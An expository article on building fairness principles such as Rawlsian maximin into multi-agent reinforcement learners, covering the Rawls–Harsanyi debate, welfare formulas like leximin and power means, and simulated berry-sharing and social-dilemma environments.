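# Fairness principles such as maximin in multi-agent learning of social norms

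## Social norms, learning agents and why fairness is added

A multi-agent system is a set of programs (agents) that act in a shared environment and affect one another's results. When agents learn by trial and error, they tend to settle into common ways of behaving, which researchers call social norms. These norms can serve every agent well or leave a few badly off. One line of research tries to prevent the bad ones by building a fairness principle into each agent's learning. The central principle in that work is maximin, which means choosing the outcome in which the worst-off agent does as well as possible. It goes back to the political philosopher John Rawls.

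A community garden gives a simple case. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, simulate four agents on a grid divided into allotments. Each agent can pick berries only in its own allotment, and some allotments yield more than others. An agent's health falls a little at every step and rises when it eats a berry; at zero the agent dies. It can also throw a berry to an agent in another allotment. Now suppose that all four learn the same habit: whoever holds a berry eats it, and nobody throws. The three agents with decent plots do well this way, so nothing in their experience pushes them to change. The fourth follows exactly the same rule on a poor plot, and its health runs down. (In the actual experiments the environment pays even ordinary agents something for throwing, so the simulated garden is kinder than this one.)

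### Norms and sanctions

"Norm" can mean a rule that a society expects its members to follow, or a standard of behaviour that is common in the society. The survey *Norm emergence in multiagent systems* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, 2019) uses the second sense, as does most research on learning agents. Woodgate and colleagues write each norm as a condition and an action ("if holding a berry, eat it") and require that at least 90% of the agents share it.

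*A systematic review of norm emergence in multi-agent systems* (Cordova, Taverner and colleagues, 2024) contrasts prescribed norms, which a central authority writes down and enforces (traffic laws), with emergent norms, which people pick up from one another and keep because they find them useful (giving up a bus seat to an elderly passenger). It also distinguishes a convention, such as the handshake, from a social norm, which carries an obligation and some penalty for ignoring it. By that standard, the garden habit is only a convention, since nobody punishes an agent for throwing a berry. Most simulation studies use a looser definition and count a behaviour as a norm once enough agents share it.

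Norm emergence is the process by which a norm forms from repeated interaction, without anyone prescribing it. Morris-Martin and colleagues stress that it is a process, because some agent has to act in a new way, and the behaviour has to spread, before an observer can count how many agents follow it. They also question whether the term "norm" fits, since many of these agents have no concept of a norm. Each has only learned which action brings the most reward, and the observer infers the norm afterwards. That doubt seems right about the garden, but the fourth agent's health falls whether or not the agents have a concept of a norm. The harm also does not require a badly designed agent. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, point out that good behaviour by the components of a system does not guarantee a good effect from the system as a whole.

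A sanction is a positive or negative reaction to behaviour. Among people, it may be formal, like a fine, or informal, like disapproval or exclusion from a group, and it may come from bystanders whom the violation did not hurt. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) defines social norms as collective patterns of sanctioning, which can prevent free-riding and failures to coordinate. A learning agent must receive a sanction as a number, because it learns only from rewards. However, sanctions can sustain bad norms as well as good ones. Morris-Martin and colleagues cite research on extortion rackets in Mafia-controlled areas, where paying is a well-established norm but does not benefit everyone.

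### How one agent learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the consequences of its own actions. At each step it observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. In the garden, the state consists of the agent's health, its berries, the distance to the nearest berry and the condition of the other agents. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. It tries to learn a policy that collects the most reward over time, with later rewards counting slightly less than immediate ones.

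A common method is to learn a quantity written $Q(s,a)$: an estimate of all the future reward that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as it can. Given good estimates the policy is easy, since the agent just takes the action with the highest $Q$. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, have agent $i$ correct its estimate after each experience, to a weighted average of the old value and the new evidence:

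$$Q_i^{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i^{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r_i + \gamma \max_{b} Q_i^{\text{old}}(s',b)\bigr).$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, $b$ is any action the agent could take there, $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later rewards, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction. Suppose an agent currently estimates the value of eating a berry at 2. It eats one, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a state where its best estimate is 3. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target value is $1 + 0.99 \times 3 = 3.97$, and with $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, from 2 to about 2.2. After many thousands of such corrections, the estimates should become reliable. The agent also has to take random actions some of the time to learn what the alternatives are worth.

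A garden has far too many states for a table of estimates. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes an observation and outputs an estimate of future reward for each action. Training adjusts the network's weights to move its estimates towards the corrected values, and the network can then produce estimates for states the agent has never encountered. Leibo and colleagues use agents of this kind, as do Woodgate and colleagues.

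The only reward in the formula is $r_i$, the agent's own. If another agent starves and this changes nothing in $r_i$, now or later, the starvation has no effect on what agent $i$ learns. The obvious place to intervene is therefore the reward. Reward shaping adds a term to it, so that the agent learns from

$$r' = r + F$$

where $r$ comes from the environment and the designer chooses $F$ to steer what the agent learns. The learning algorithm itself stays as it was. In a RAWL·E agent, the design that Woodgate and colleagues propose, $F$ is a sanction that the agent gives to itself, computed from the position of the worst-off agent. Shaping has a price, which Woodgate and colleagues acknowledge: it puts different objectives on a single numerical scale, so that the agent implicitly trades one against another. A large enough reward for eating can outweigh any penalty for neglecting a neighbour.

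### What changes when everyone learns

With one learner, the environment answers the same action in the same way, at least on average. With several, this stops being true. The tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the change as a formula for the chance that agent $i$, taking action $a$ in state $s$, ends up in state $s'$. With just one other agent, $j$, it comes down to

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{b} \pi_j(b \mid o_j)\; T(s' \mid s, a, b).$$

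The sum runs over every action $b$ that the other agent might take, and $T$ is the chance that the two actions together lead to $s'$. Each action is weighted by its probability under the other agent's current policy $\pi_j$, given what that agent observes ($o_j$). When that policy changes, so does $P_i$, and with more agents there are more policies that can change. The fourth gardener's chance of having a berry at the next step depends on whether the neighbours have recently learned to throw or to stop throwing, and the gardener cannot see their policies. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) calls this by its usual name, the moving target problem: when one agent updates its policy, the best response for another shifts, and the second agent has to adapt in turn. Leibo and colleagues accept this difficulty and let each agent treat the others as part of a slowly changing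 environment, without reasoning about how they learn.

Such a process can settle on an unfair outcome, even among agents with the same aims. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) reports simulations in which travellers from two starting points learn which routes to take, and routes slow down as more travellers use them. When both groups learned at the same rate, the difference between their travel times stayed around zero. When one group learned faster, it gained a lasting advantage, but the system's overall efficiency appeared unaffected, so that measure alone would not have revealed the inequality.

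Much of the research on selfish learners concerns social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. The standard definition uses two players who each cooperate or defect, and four payoffs: $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection, $S$ for cooperating with a defector, and $T$ for defecting against a cooperator. Leibo and colleagues state the conditions as follows.

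- $R > P$ and $R > S$: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, and it beats being exploited.
- $2R > T + S$: cooperating together beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- $T > R$ (greed) or $P > S$ (fear): at least one motive to defect exists.

The Prisoner's Dilemma with $R=3$, $P=1$, $S=0$ and $T=4$ meets all of these conditions and contains both motives. Real dilemmas play out over time, so the same researchers extended the conditions from single moves to whole policies. In their game Gathering, two agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. Each can also fire a beam, which earns no reward but removes the other agent from the game for a while after two hits. The agents learned to fire often when apples grew back slowly, because removing the rival left all the apples to the remaining agent. They were less aggressive when apples were plentiful.

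In a social dilemma, mutual selfishness hurts everyone, so every agent has something to gain from a better norm. The garden is worse in this respect because the three well-placed gardeners lose nothing when nobody throws. If they learned only from their own rewards, they would find no reason to feed the fourth, however long they trained.

### The case for a principle, and the case against

Early research on emerging norms focused on convergence rather than fairness. In *On the emergence of social conventions*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) studied when and how quickly agents that meet in random pairs come to use the same strategy. Their agents follow a rule called highest cumulative reward, under which an agent switches to the other action if that action has earned it more in total over the last $m$ rounds than its current one. They proved that, for a certain class of games, the population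 reaches a convention with probability arbitrarily close to 1 given enough rounds, and then never leaves it. Woodgate and colleagues list this rule among methods that maximise the welfare of society as a whole, which is not quite right, since each agent adds up only its own past payoffs. The question of who a convention disadvantages could not arise, because Shoham and Tennenholtz considered only symmetric games, where two players who act alike get the same payoff. (They use "maximin" for the payoff an agent can guarantee itself, not for the payoff of a group's worst-off member.) Later methods did consider totals across agents; Agrawal and co-authors (2022), for example, selected norms by the sum of the payoffs that other agents receive. But a sum also ignores distribution. Four gardeners with 10, 10, 10 and 0 berries have 30 in total, and four with 7 each have 28, so the sum favours the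 first group even though one of its gardeners has nothing.

In another family of methods, agents learn good behaviour by watching experts, inferring rules from the behaviour around them, or asking people to rank their values. Woodgate and colleagues direct their argument mainly at these methods. Observed behaviour and stated preferences are facts about how things are, and such facts alone cannot establish how things ought to be, which philosophers call the is-ought gap. If the existing behaviour is unjust, an agent that copies it faithfully will help to spread the injustice. Woodgate and colleagues conclude that agents need a principle from normative ethics, the study of which actions are right, because the justification for such a principle does not depend on what any particular society does.

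Some experimental evidence supports the worry about copying. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that infer norms by watching others and then comply with them. The agents converged on shared norms without any enforcement, but many of these norms served no purpose. This is probably because the agents had an internal penalty for breaking norms, which can also stabilise inefficient or even harmful ones. The experiment shows that copying does not select for good norms, but it is weaker evidence about injustice because the norms it exposed were mostly pointless.

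The argument shows that copying is not enough, but it leaves open which principle should take its place. The gap applies to the designer too. Woodgate and colleagues describe maximin as "widely respected", but that is a fact about what people think, so the case for maximin has to rest on Rawls's reasons for it.

Some learning agents become fair without an added fairness principle. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Standard theory predicts very lopsided offers, but human proposers typically offer 40 to 50%. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes two studies in which agents using $Q$-learning arrived at fair offers without any outside factor to encourage them. This is a counterexample to the idea that fairness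 must always come from the designer. It probably does not carry over to the garden, because the fourth gardener cannot punish unfairness by rejecting an offer, as the responder in the ultimatum game can.

The main objection to adding a principle is that somebody has to choose it, and reasonable people disagree about which one. Woodgate (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, raises this objection to her own research programme, warning that an AI system designed around one moral doctrine may impose it on people who reject it. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, sorted the ethical principles they found in computer science into a tree with 25 nodes. Different principles can recommend different actions in the same situation. A poorly chosen principle can also do harm. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) argues that rewards designed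 to equalise agents can penalise one that is cooperating fully, because its circumstances let it earn more than the others.

Woodgate replies that a stated principle makes the reasons for a decision explicit. Anyone who wants to know why an agent threw a berry can look up the principle, read the philosophical case for it and dispute that case. A norm copied from a crowd comes without such reasons. It also counts in the reply's favour that a designer who adds no principle has still chosen a reward, usually with less argument. The reply is a good answer to the charge that the choice is hidden, but it does not settle the disagreement itself. Woodgate leaves to further research how an agent should take account of the beliefs of the people it affects.

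## Maximin and the other fairness criteria an agent can compute

Rawls (1958) began his argument for maximin, in *Justice as Fairness*, by imagining people who already live under shared practices and discuss from time to time whether anybody has a fair complaint about them. These people mostly look after their own interests, and none of them is powerful enough to dominate the rest. Before they hear any complaints, they have to agree on principles for judging all of them, and the agreement will bind them later, in circumstances nobody can foresee. It is risky for anyone to tailor a principle to their own case, because a principle that suits them now may work against them later. Rawls compares their caution to that of someone designing a practice in which an enemy will assign the designer's place.

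Such people, Rawls thinks, would start from equality and accept an inequality only if everyone gains from it, for example because higher pay draws out better work. Suppose that four agents could live under any of three practices, and that the numbers give each agent's well-being (a study's measure of how an agent is faring):

- A = (10, 10, 10, 10)
- B = (4, 20, 20, 20)
- C = (11, 11, 11, 25)

The step from A to C passes this test, since all four agents gain. The step from A to B fails because the first agent loses 6. The other three gain 10 each, but Rawls does not allow gains in one position to make up for losses in another. The 1958 rule is not yet maximin, because it separates acceptable inequalities from unacceptable ones but gives no way to choose between two practices that both pass.

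Rawls's 1971 book, *A Theory of Justice*, supplies the ranking. Rawls still denies that larger advantages for many can outweigh sacrifices imposed on a few, but the people who choose the principles now do so behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own social position, interests or talents. He calls this starting point the original position, and he treats the principles that people would agree on there as fair because the starting point is fair. One of them is the difference principle, which ranks institutions by how well their least advantaged members do. Someone behind the veil could turn out to be the agent with 4 in B. The worst place in C is worth 11, so C is the best of the three by the difference principle.

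### Whether the veil leads to maximin

The economist John Harsanyi used the same thought experiment before Rawls but drew a different conclusion. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, supposes that a person behind the veil has the same chance, $1/n$, of landing in each of the $n$ places in society. A rational person would then pick the society with the highest expected well-being, which is the same as the highest average well-being. This person picks B, with an average of 16, over C, with an average of 14.5. Whether the veil leads to maximin therefore depends on how the people behind it deal with uncertainty, and *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists maximin as one of four criteria for choosing when nobody knows the probabilities.

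Harsanyi also thinks maximin is a terrible rule for such choices, because in effect it treats the worst case as certain. Someone offered a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago would have to refuse the Chicago job because the plane there might crash, however small the risk.

Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, says that maximin as a criterion of equity is very different from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty, and sets out to defend the first without relying on the second. The two give opposite recommendations in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version used by Bench-Capon and Modgil (2019) in *Representing Norms with Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The equity criterion recommends mutual cooperation because the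 worst-off player gets 3 there, compared with 1 under mutual defection and 0 when only one player defects. A cautious player using the choice rule would defect, since the worst possible payoff is 1 from defecting and 0 from cooperating.

Agents such as RAWL·E use the criterion of equity, because they compare the positions of several agents in the same outcome. Harsanyi's plane example therefore does not count against them. But because they are not gambling on which position they will occupy, caution about one's own fate does not support maximin either. The remaining support for maximin is the idea from 1958 that a practice should be acceptable from every position in it, including the worst. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals. On his account, Rawls's model expresses autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's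 expresses impersonality by adding up everyone's utility. That seems right, and if so, a designer cannot determine by calculation which criterion to program.

### The formulas

Let $u_i$ be the well-being of agent $i$, and let $u_{(1)} \le u_{(2)} \le \dots \le u_{(n)}$ be the same values sorted from the worst-off agent to the best-off.

- Maximin prefers the outcome with the largest $\min_i u_i$, the minimum experience.
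- Leximin compares $u_{(1)}$ first. If two outcomes tie, it compares $u_{(2)}$, then $u_{(3)}$, and so on.
- The utilitarian principle prefers the largest $\sum_i u_i$.
- The egalitarian principle prefers the smallest differences, measured for example by the Gini index $G = \dfrac{\sum_i \sum_j |u_i - u_j|}{2n \sum_i u_i}$.
- Proportional fairness prefers the largest $\sum_i \log u_i$, which is the same as the largest product of the $u_i$.

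A fourth outcome, D = (11, 11, 12, 24), helps to tell these apart.

| Outcome | Minimum | Sum | Gini index | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 0 | 10,000 |
| B | 4 | 64 | 0.19 | 32,000 |
| C | 11 | 58 | 0.18 | 33,275 |
| D | 11 | 58 | 0.17 | 34,848 |

The sum ranks B first and the Gini index ranks A first, even though every agent is better off in C than in A. The Gini index would even give (1, 1, 1, 1) the same perfect score as A. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, separate measures of dispersion from welfare functions for roughly this reason. On their account, a good welfare function ignores which agent gets which amount, rises when a better-off agent passes resources to a worse-off one, and never penalises an outcome in which everyone has at least as much. Designers who measure dispersion usually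 combine it with the total, so that destroying well-being lowers the score.

C and D tie for first place under maximin. D is C after the best-off agent gives one unit to another agent, and this transfer leaves the minimum at 11. Leximin also compares the higher positions. The two worst-off positions have the same value in C and D, but the third is worth 12 in D and 11 in C, so leximin ranks D higher. Rawls includes this refinement in his lexical version of the difference principle, which Shenoy and Martin restate as a comparison that moves up one position at a time until only the best-off representative is left.

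However, leximin can require one person to give up a lot so that another gains a little. In *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*, Gibson compares the distributions (6, 6, 2) and (55, 5, 2). Leximin ranks the first higher, even though it gives one person 49 fewer units and another only one more. Gibson also doubts that maximin or leximin, stated as absolute priority for the worst-off, matches Rawls's considered view.

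Leximin is also hard to use for an agent that learns from a numerical reward, because it ranks lists without giving each one a score. The generalised Gini function, which Kumar and Yeoh also describe, approximates leximin with a single number. It sorts the values from worst-off to best-off and adds them up using weights that never increase along the list. With weights of 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001, C scores 11.014 and D scores 11.022. The function is the same as maximin when all the weight is on the worst-off, and it is the average when the weights are equal.

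Proportional fairness came out of telecommunications, where engineers needed a rule for sharing capacity. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, define an allocation $x^*$ as proportionally fair if, for every other possible allocation $x$,

$$\sum_{i} \frac{u_i(x) - u_i(x^*)}{u_i(x^*)} \le 0.$$

An allocation passes this test if no alternative brings percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. When every blend of two allocations is also possible, the allocation that passes is the one with the largest sum of logarithms. With a short list of separate options, the allocation with the largest sum may fail the test. None of the four outcomes here passes, although D has the largest sum. In a move from D to B, the first agent loses 64% and the fourth loses 17%, but the other two gain 82% and 67%.

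The product gives the worst-off limited protection. If the first agent in B had 5 instead of 4, the product would be 40,000 and B would rank first. Logarithms also require every $u_i$ to be positive, which is awkward in a simulation where agents can run out of food.

### One family with a single dial

The sum, the product and the minimum look like three unrelated ideas, but they are settings of one formula, the power mean:

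$$M_\rho(u) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} u_i^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

At $\rho = 1$, $M_\rho$ is the ordinary average, which ranks outcomes as the sum does for a fixed number of agents. Near $\rho = 0$, each $u_i^\rho$ is approximately $1 + \rho \log u_i$, and $M_\rho$ approaches the geometric mean $\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log u_i\right)$, which ranks outcomes as the product does. As $\rho \to -\infty$, factoring the smallest value $m$ out of the brackets leaves the terms $(u_i/m)^\rho$, which approach zero for every agent above the minimum, so $M_\rho$ approaches $m$.

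| Exponent $\rho$ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 16.0 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 13.4 | 13.5 | 13.7 |
| −1 | 10 | 10.0 | 12.8 | 13.0 |
| −10 | 10 | 4.6 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| −∞ | 10 | 4 | 11 | 11 |

B's score falls steadily as the exponent drops. D still scores higher than C at −10, and the two tie only in the limit. A strongly negative but finite exponent therefore behaves much like leximin here, and unlike leximin it gives the agent a number.

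Another common version, $\alpha$-fairness, sums $u_i^{1-\alpha}/(1-\alpha)$ over agents, or $\log u_i$ when $\alpha = 1$. It ranks outcomes the same way as the power mean with $\rho = 1 - \alpha$. So $\alpha = 0$ gives the sum, $\alpha = 1$ gives proportional fairness, and maximin is the limit as $\alpha \to \infty$. The Gini index is not in this family, because it can worsen when everybody gains, while a power mean never falls in that case.

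Papers sometimes misdescribe what $\rho$ does. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) applies a weighted version of this formula to an agent's own reward and the rewards of others. Wei and colleagues write that an agent with $\rho = 0$ does not consider inequity. On the standard reading, that describes $\rho = 1$. With two equally weighted agents, rewards of 12 and 12 score the same as rewards of 4 and 20 at $\rho = 1$, since both pairs score 12. At $\rho = 0$, the equal pair still scores 12 but the unequal pair scores about 8.9, so the agent gives inequity considerable weight.

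Their experiments fit the standard reading better. The agents they present as having fairness preferences use exponents of 0.2 and 0.6, which would not express a preference for fairness if zero meant indifference. In one of their games, equality rose as they lowered $\rho$ from 1.0 to −0.2. The sentence is probably a slip, and it does not affect the results. They also say that agents pursue completely equal rewards as $\rho$ goes to minus infinity. This holds when the agents divide a fixed total, but in general the limit is maximin, which prefers the unequal C to the equal A.

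### Tiny gains and large losses

Harsanyi's moral objection is that under maximin, any benefit to the worst-off, however small, outweighs any loss to everyone else. This objection does not depend on gambling. For example, maximin prefers C to (10.9, 100, 100, 100) because C's minimum is 11. In one of Harsanyi's cases, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully with the drug. The other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with it. The difference principle requires giving the drug to the second patient, who is worse off, but Harsanyi thinks that both utilitarianism and common sense favor giving it to the first.

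According to Harsanyi, Rawls knew that his principle had such implications and defended them with Kant's demand that we treat people as ends and never merely as means. Harsanyi finds this defence forced, and his reply seems convincing. He argues that denying a patient a drug does not use that patient as a means, and that if refusing the cancer patient did count as using him, refusing the other patient, who stands to lose far more, would be a worse case of the same thing.

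In his other reply, from 1974, Rawls says he never meant the criterion for doctors and their patients: "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle." Harsanyi calls this defence inept. A health service has to decide whether scarce staff should go to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, a choice that affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asks at what number of people the moral principles are supposed to change.

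He is right that the number of people cannot matter. But "macro" can be read more charitably as referring to institutions, which shape people's prospects over a whole life, rather than single decisions. Rawls also thought such extreme trade-offs unrealistic, given the other principles that accompany this one. That may be true of a society with equal liberties and offices open to all, but an agent in a simulated garden has neither. Whether it faces a choice between a tiny benefit for one agent and a large one for three depends on the garden's design.

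Harsanyi concedes that maximin and utilitarianism lead to similar policies in most situations, and that maximin can serve as a workable approximation, for instance in studies of income tax. He objects to treating it as a basic principle of morality. Someone who only wants a practical rule for an agent could accept nearly everything he says and still use maximin, provided that the agent rarely meets the extreme cases.

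### Comparing one agent's well-being with another's

Harsanyi attributes this practical value partly to the fact that maximin depends less than utilitarianism on detailed comparisons between people. Comparing sums requires knowing how much one person gains relative to another's loss, while maximin requires knowing only who is worst off in each outcome and which of these worst-off positions is best. If every number in the example is replaced by its logarithm, the outcome with the highest sum changes from B to D, but C and D still have the highest minimum.

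Maximin does need a common scale, though. Tripling only the first agent's numbers, as if measuring its well-being in smaller units, changes B to (12, 20, 20, 20). B's minimum is now 12 and C's is still 11, so maximin picks B. Proportional fairness is unaffected because the change triples every product, which keeps their order the same.

Rawls doubted that anyone could make such comparisons reliably, and Harsanyi replied that people cannot avoid making them. For example, to judge whether a diet rich in fish is fair to the students in a dormitory, we have to ask how much those students like fish. Harsanyi's method is to imagine having another person's circumstances and tastes. This assumes that the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences, and he admits that people often get it wrong.

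Woodgate and Ajmeri point out that putting an ethical principle into practice first requires a definition of welfare. In a simulation, the designer defines well-being by one formula for all agents, so comparing them seems to pose no problem. In the systems Woodgate and Ajmeri have in mind, each agent acts on behalf of a person, and the definition has to reflect how that person is really doing. An agent that computes a minimum from food and health will treat two people with equal food and health as equally well off, even though their positions may be very different.

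### From institutions to single acts

Every version of Rawls's argument concerns institutions. The 1958 paper defines a practice as an activity with rules that set out offices, moves and penalties, such as a market or a system of property. It sets aside the justice of particular actions and warns against requiring each change in particular people's positions to be just in isolation. Legal scholars still dispute how far the principle reaches. *On Rawlsian Contractualism and the Private Law* describes a nearly universal view that the principle does not cover private law, which includes contracts between individuals. Freeman (2024), in *A Response to David Blankfein-Tabachnick & Kevin A. Kordana, on Rawlsian Contractualism*, applies the difference principle to much of the law of property and contract but not to all of tort law (compensation for wrongs). The two scholars he answers would apply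 it to tort law as well.

None of these positions covers an agent deciding whether to throw a berry. Using maximin to score single acts is an adaptation, and citing Rawls does not by itself justify it. Rawls also gave basic liberties priority over economic and social interests, which an agent that computes only a minimum leaves out.

Still, there is a reasonable case for the adaptation. When norms emerge from what learning agents repeatedly do, a principle can influence those norms only through the agents' choices. An agent's policy also covers every situation the agent might face, so it is more like a standing rule than a single transaction. The purpose is also close to Rawls's, because Woodgate and Ajmeri want ethical principles to govern whole systems, which they contrast with the narrower ethics of one agent's decisions.

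The adaptation can go wrong when a good rule requires a harsh act. Bench-Capon and Modgil work through the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, in which each can work or play in summer and anyone without food in winter dies. They compare whole patterns of behaviour by how the worst-off fares. The best pattern is for both to work, which gives the norm that everyone must work in summer. To enforce it, they add a second norm, that a worker must refuse food to anyone who did not work. Suppose the grasshopper played in summer. In winter, both survive if the ant shares its surplus, but the grasshopper dies if the ant refuses. Under maximin applied to that single act, the ant should share. An agent that scores its acts one at a time would therefore feed the grasshopper every winter, and the first norm would lose its penalty.

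## The simulated resource-sharing tasks and what is measured in them

How often a learning agent must choose whether to share food depends on how its environment is designed. Woodgate and her co-authors test their maximin agents in small simulated worlds where agents pick berries and some can reach more food than others. Studies of selfish learners more often use tasks in which every agent has the same access to food but cooperating reduces an agent's own reward. Success in one kind of task is only weak evidence of success in the other.

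### Three berry worlds

Woodgate and colleagues use two worlds, each with four agents and 12 berries at random places on a grid. In the capabilities harvest, the grid is 8 by 4 squares and agents can go anywhere, but tall agents see only the berries in trees and short agents see only those on the ground. The allotment harvest is the community garden from the first example, on a 16 by 4 grid.

The other rules are the same in both worlds. The agents act one after another, in a new random order at each step. An agent can move one square, eat a berry from its bag or throw a berry to another agent. It automatically forages in the square where it stands. To throw, it needs a berry, a recipient and at least 0.6 health. Woodgate and colleagues do not explain how an agent chooses among several possible recipients. This matters because throwing a berry to a well-fed neighbour does not help the worst-off.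 An episode ends after 50 steps, or earlier if all four agents die. Each society goes through 2,000 test episodes.

Whenever an agent eats a berry, a new one grows at a random place. As long as no agent dies, the world therefore always holds 12 berries, either growing or in an agent's bag. Agents can't deplete the supply by eating too much, but an agent that hoards berries keeps them from the others.

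The third world, the colours harvest, comes from *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025). Each agent can collect berries of only one colour, and some colours are more plentiful than others. Agents again move freely and can throw berries across the grid. Woodgate and Ajmeri give the grid size and the number of agents only in their published code. Each society plays 1,000 episodes of up to 200 steps. The longer limit gives agents more time to starve. The average episode ended after roughly 95 to 107 steps, depending on the type of agent, so many societies died out long before the limit.

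### Tasks in which cooperating is costly

Commons Harvest and Clean Up are standard tests for algorithms in social dilemmas. Both belong to Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test worlds. SocialJax, a newer suite built for speed, also includes versions of them. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) run both tasks with seven agents and episodes of 2,000 steps.

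In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples from four large patches and two small ones, and each apple brings a reward of 1. At each step, a picked apple grows back with a probability proportional to the number of apples left in its patch. If the agents take the last apple, nothing grows in that patch again. The agent that picks an apple gets the whole reward, but the slower regrowth leaves fewer apples for all seven.

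Willis and colleagues trained agents on this task while adding players one at a time. With two to four players, the agents kept the patches productive in all five training runs. With five to seven, they quickly ate all the apples and the patches died. The rules were the same throughout, but as the group grew, each agent bore a smaller share of the damage from eating an extra apple, and eventually that share was too small to deter overharvesting.

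In Clean Up, pollution builds up in a river and slows the growth of apples nearby, until at 40% pollution none grow. An agent that cleans the river gives up time it could spend picking apples, and the others can eat the apples its cleaning makes possible. In the standard settings, pollution rises faster than one agent can remove it, so one agent cannot keep the apples growing by itself.

In a third Melting Pot game, Externality Mushrooms, five agents eat mushrooms whose colour determines who is rewarded and by how much. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, split equally among all five, so the eater gets 0.4. A blue one gives 3, split equally among the other four, so each of them gets 0.75 and the eater gets nothing. Orange mushrooms destroy red ones, so agents can use them to punish. Eating any mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so a group of selfish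 agents fills the map with red ones.

In these games the agents all have the same abilities, so any inequality comes from what they do, for example if the same two agents always clean the river. In the berry worlds, the environment puts some agents at a disadvantage before anyone acts, which makes these worlds the more natural test of maximin.

However, the berry worlds also reward agents for helping. An agent receives 0.5 each time it throws a berry to another, whereas cleaning the river brings no comparable reward. Woodgate and colleagues added this reward deliberately, and ordinary agents receive it too, so their experiments test what a fairness principle adds for agents that already have some reason to help. Ordinary agents still have an incentive to keep the berry, because the reward for eating it is 1.

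A measure that Willis and colleagues use for the social dilemmas shows how much the payment changes. They let each of $n$ agents keep a share $s$ of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the others, so that agent $i$ ends up with

$$R_i' = s R_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1} \sum_{j \ne i} R_j.$$

At $s = 1$ every agent is purely selfish, and at $s = 1/n$ all agents receive the same reward. The self-interest level of a task is the largest $s$ at which the agents still prefer to cooperate. A high level means they need to care only a little about one another to cooperate.

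The same formula gives a rough illustration of the choice over a single berry among four ordinary gardeners, ignoring what happens after someone eats it. An agent that eats the berry itself gets $s$. If it throws the berry and the recipient eats it, the thrower gets $0.5s + (1-s)/3$, which is larger whenever $s$ is below 0.4. Without the payment, the thrower would get only $(1-s)/3$, which is larger only when $s$ is below 0.25, and 0.25 is already full sharing. The berry is worth 1 to whoever eats it, so an agent that cares only about the total has no reason to throw it unless the throw prevents a death. A fairness principle gives it a reason, but so does the payment in the actual experiments, which makes it harder to tell how much of the throwing comes from the principle. The payment also means that an agent that has learned to throw berries may not clean a river when nobody pays it to.

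### Well-being and the four measures

Woodgate and colleagues record two quantities for each agent: the number of berries it has eaten and its well-being. If $h$ is the agent's health, $b$ the number of berries in its bag, $g$ the health gained from eating one and $d$ the health lost per step, then

$$\text{well-being} = \frac{h + b\,g}{d}.$$

This is the number of steps the agent could survive on its health and its bag if it never found another berry. (The printed formula divides by a decay rate of −0.01, which would make every value negative, so the divisor must be the rate's absolute value.) With $g = 0.1$ and $d = 0.01$, picking up a berry adds 10 steps to an agent's total. Eating it doesn't change the total, because the 10 steps only move from the bag to the agent's health, and throwing it transfers them to the recipient. Every agent's total also falls by 1 at each step.

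Four measures then describe the society.

- Minimum experience is the lowest value that any agent has, for well-being or for berries eaten.
- Inequality is the Gini index of the same values.
- Social welfare is their total.
- Robustness is the length of the episode.

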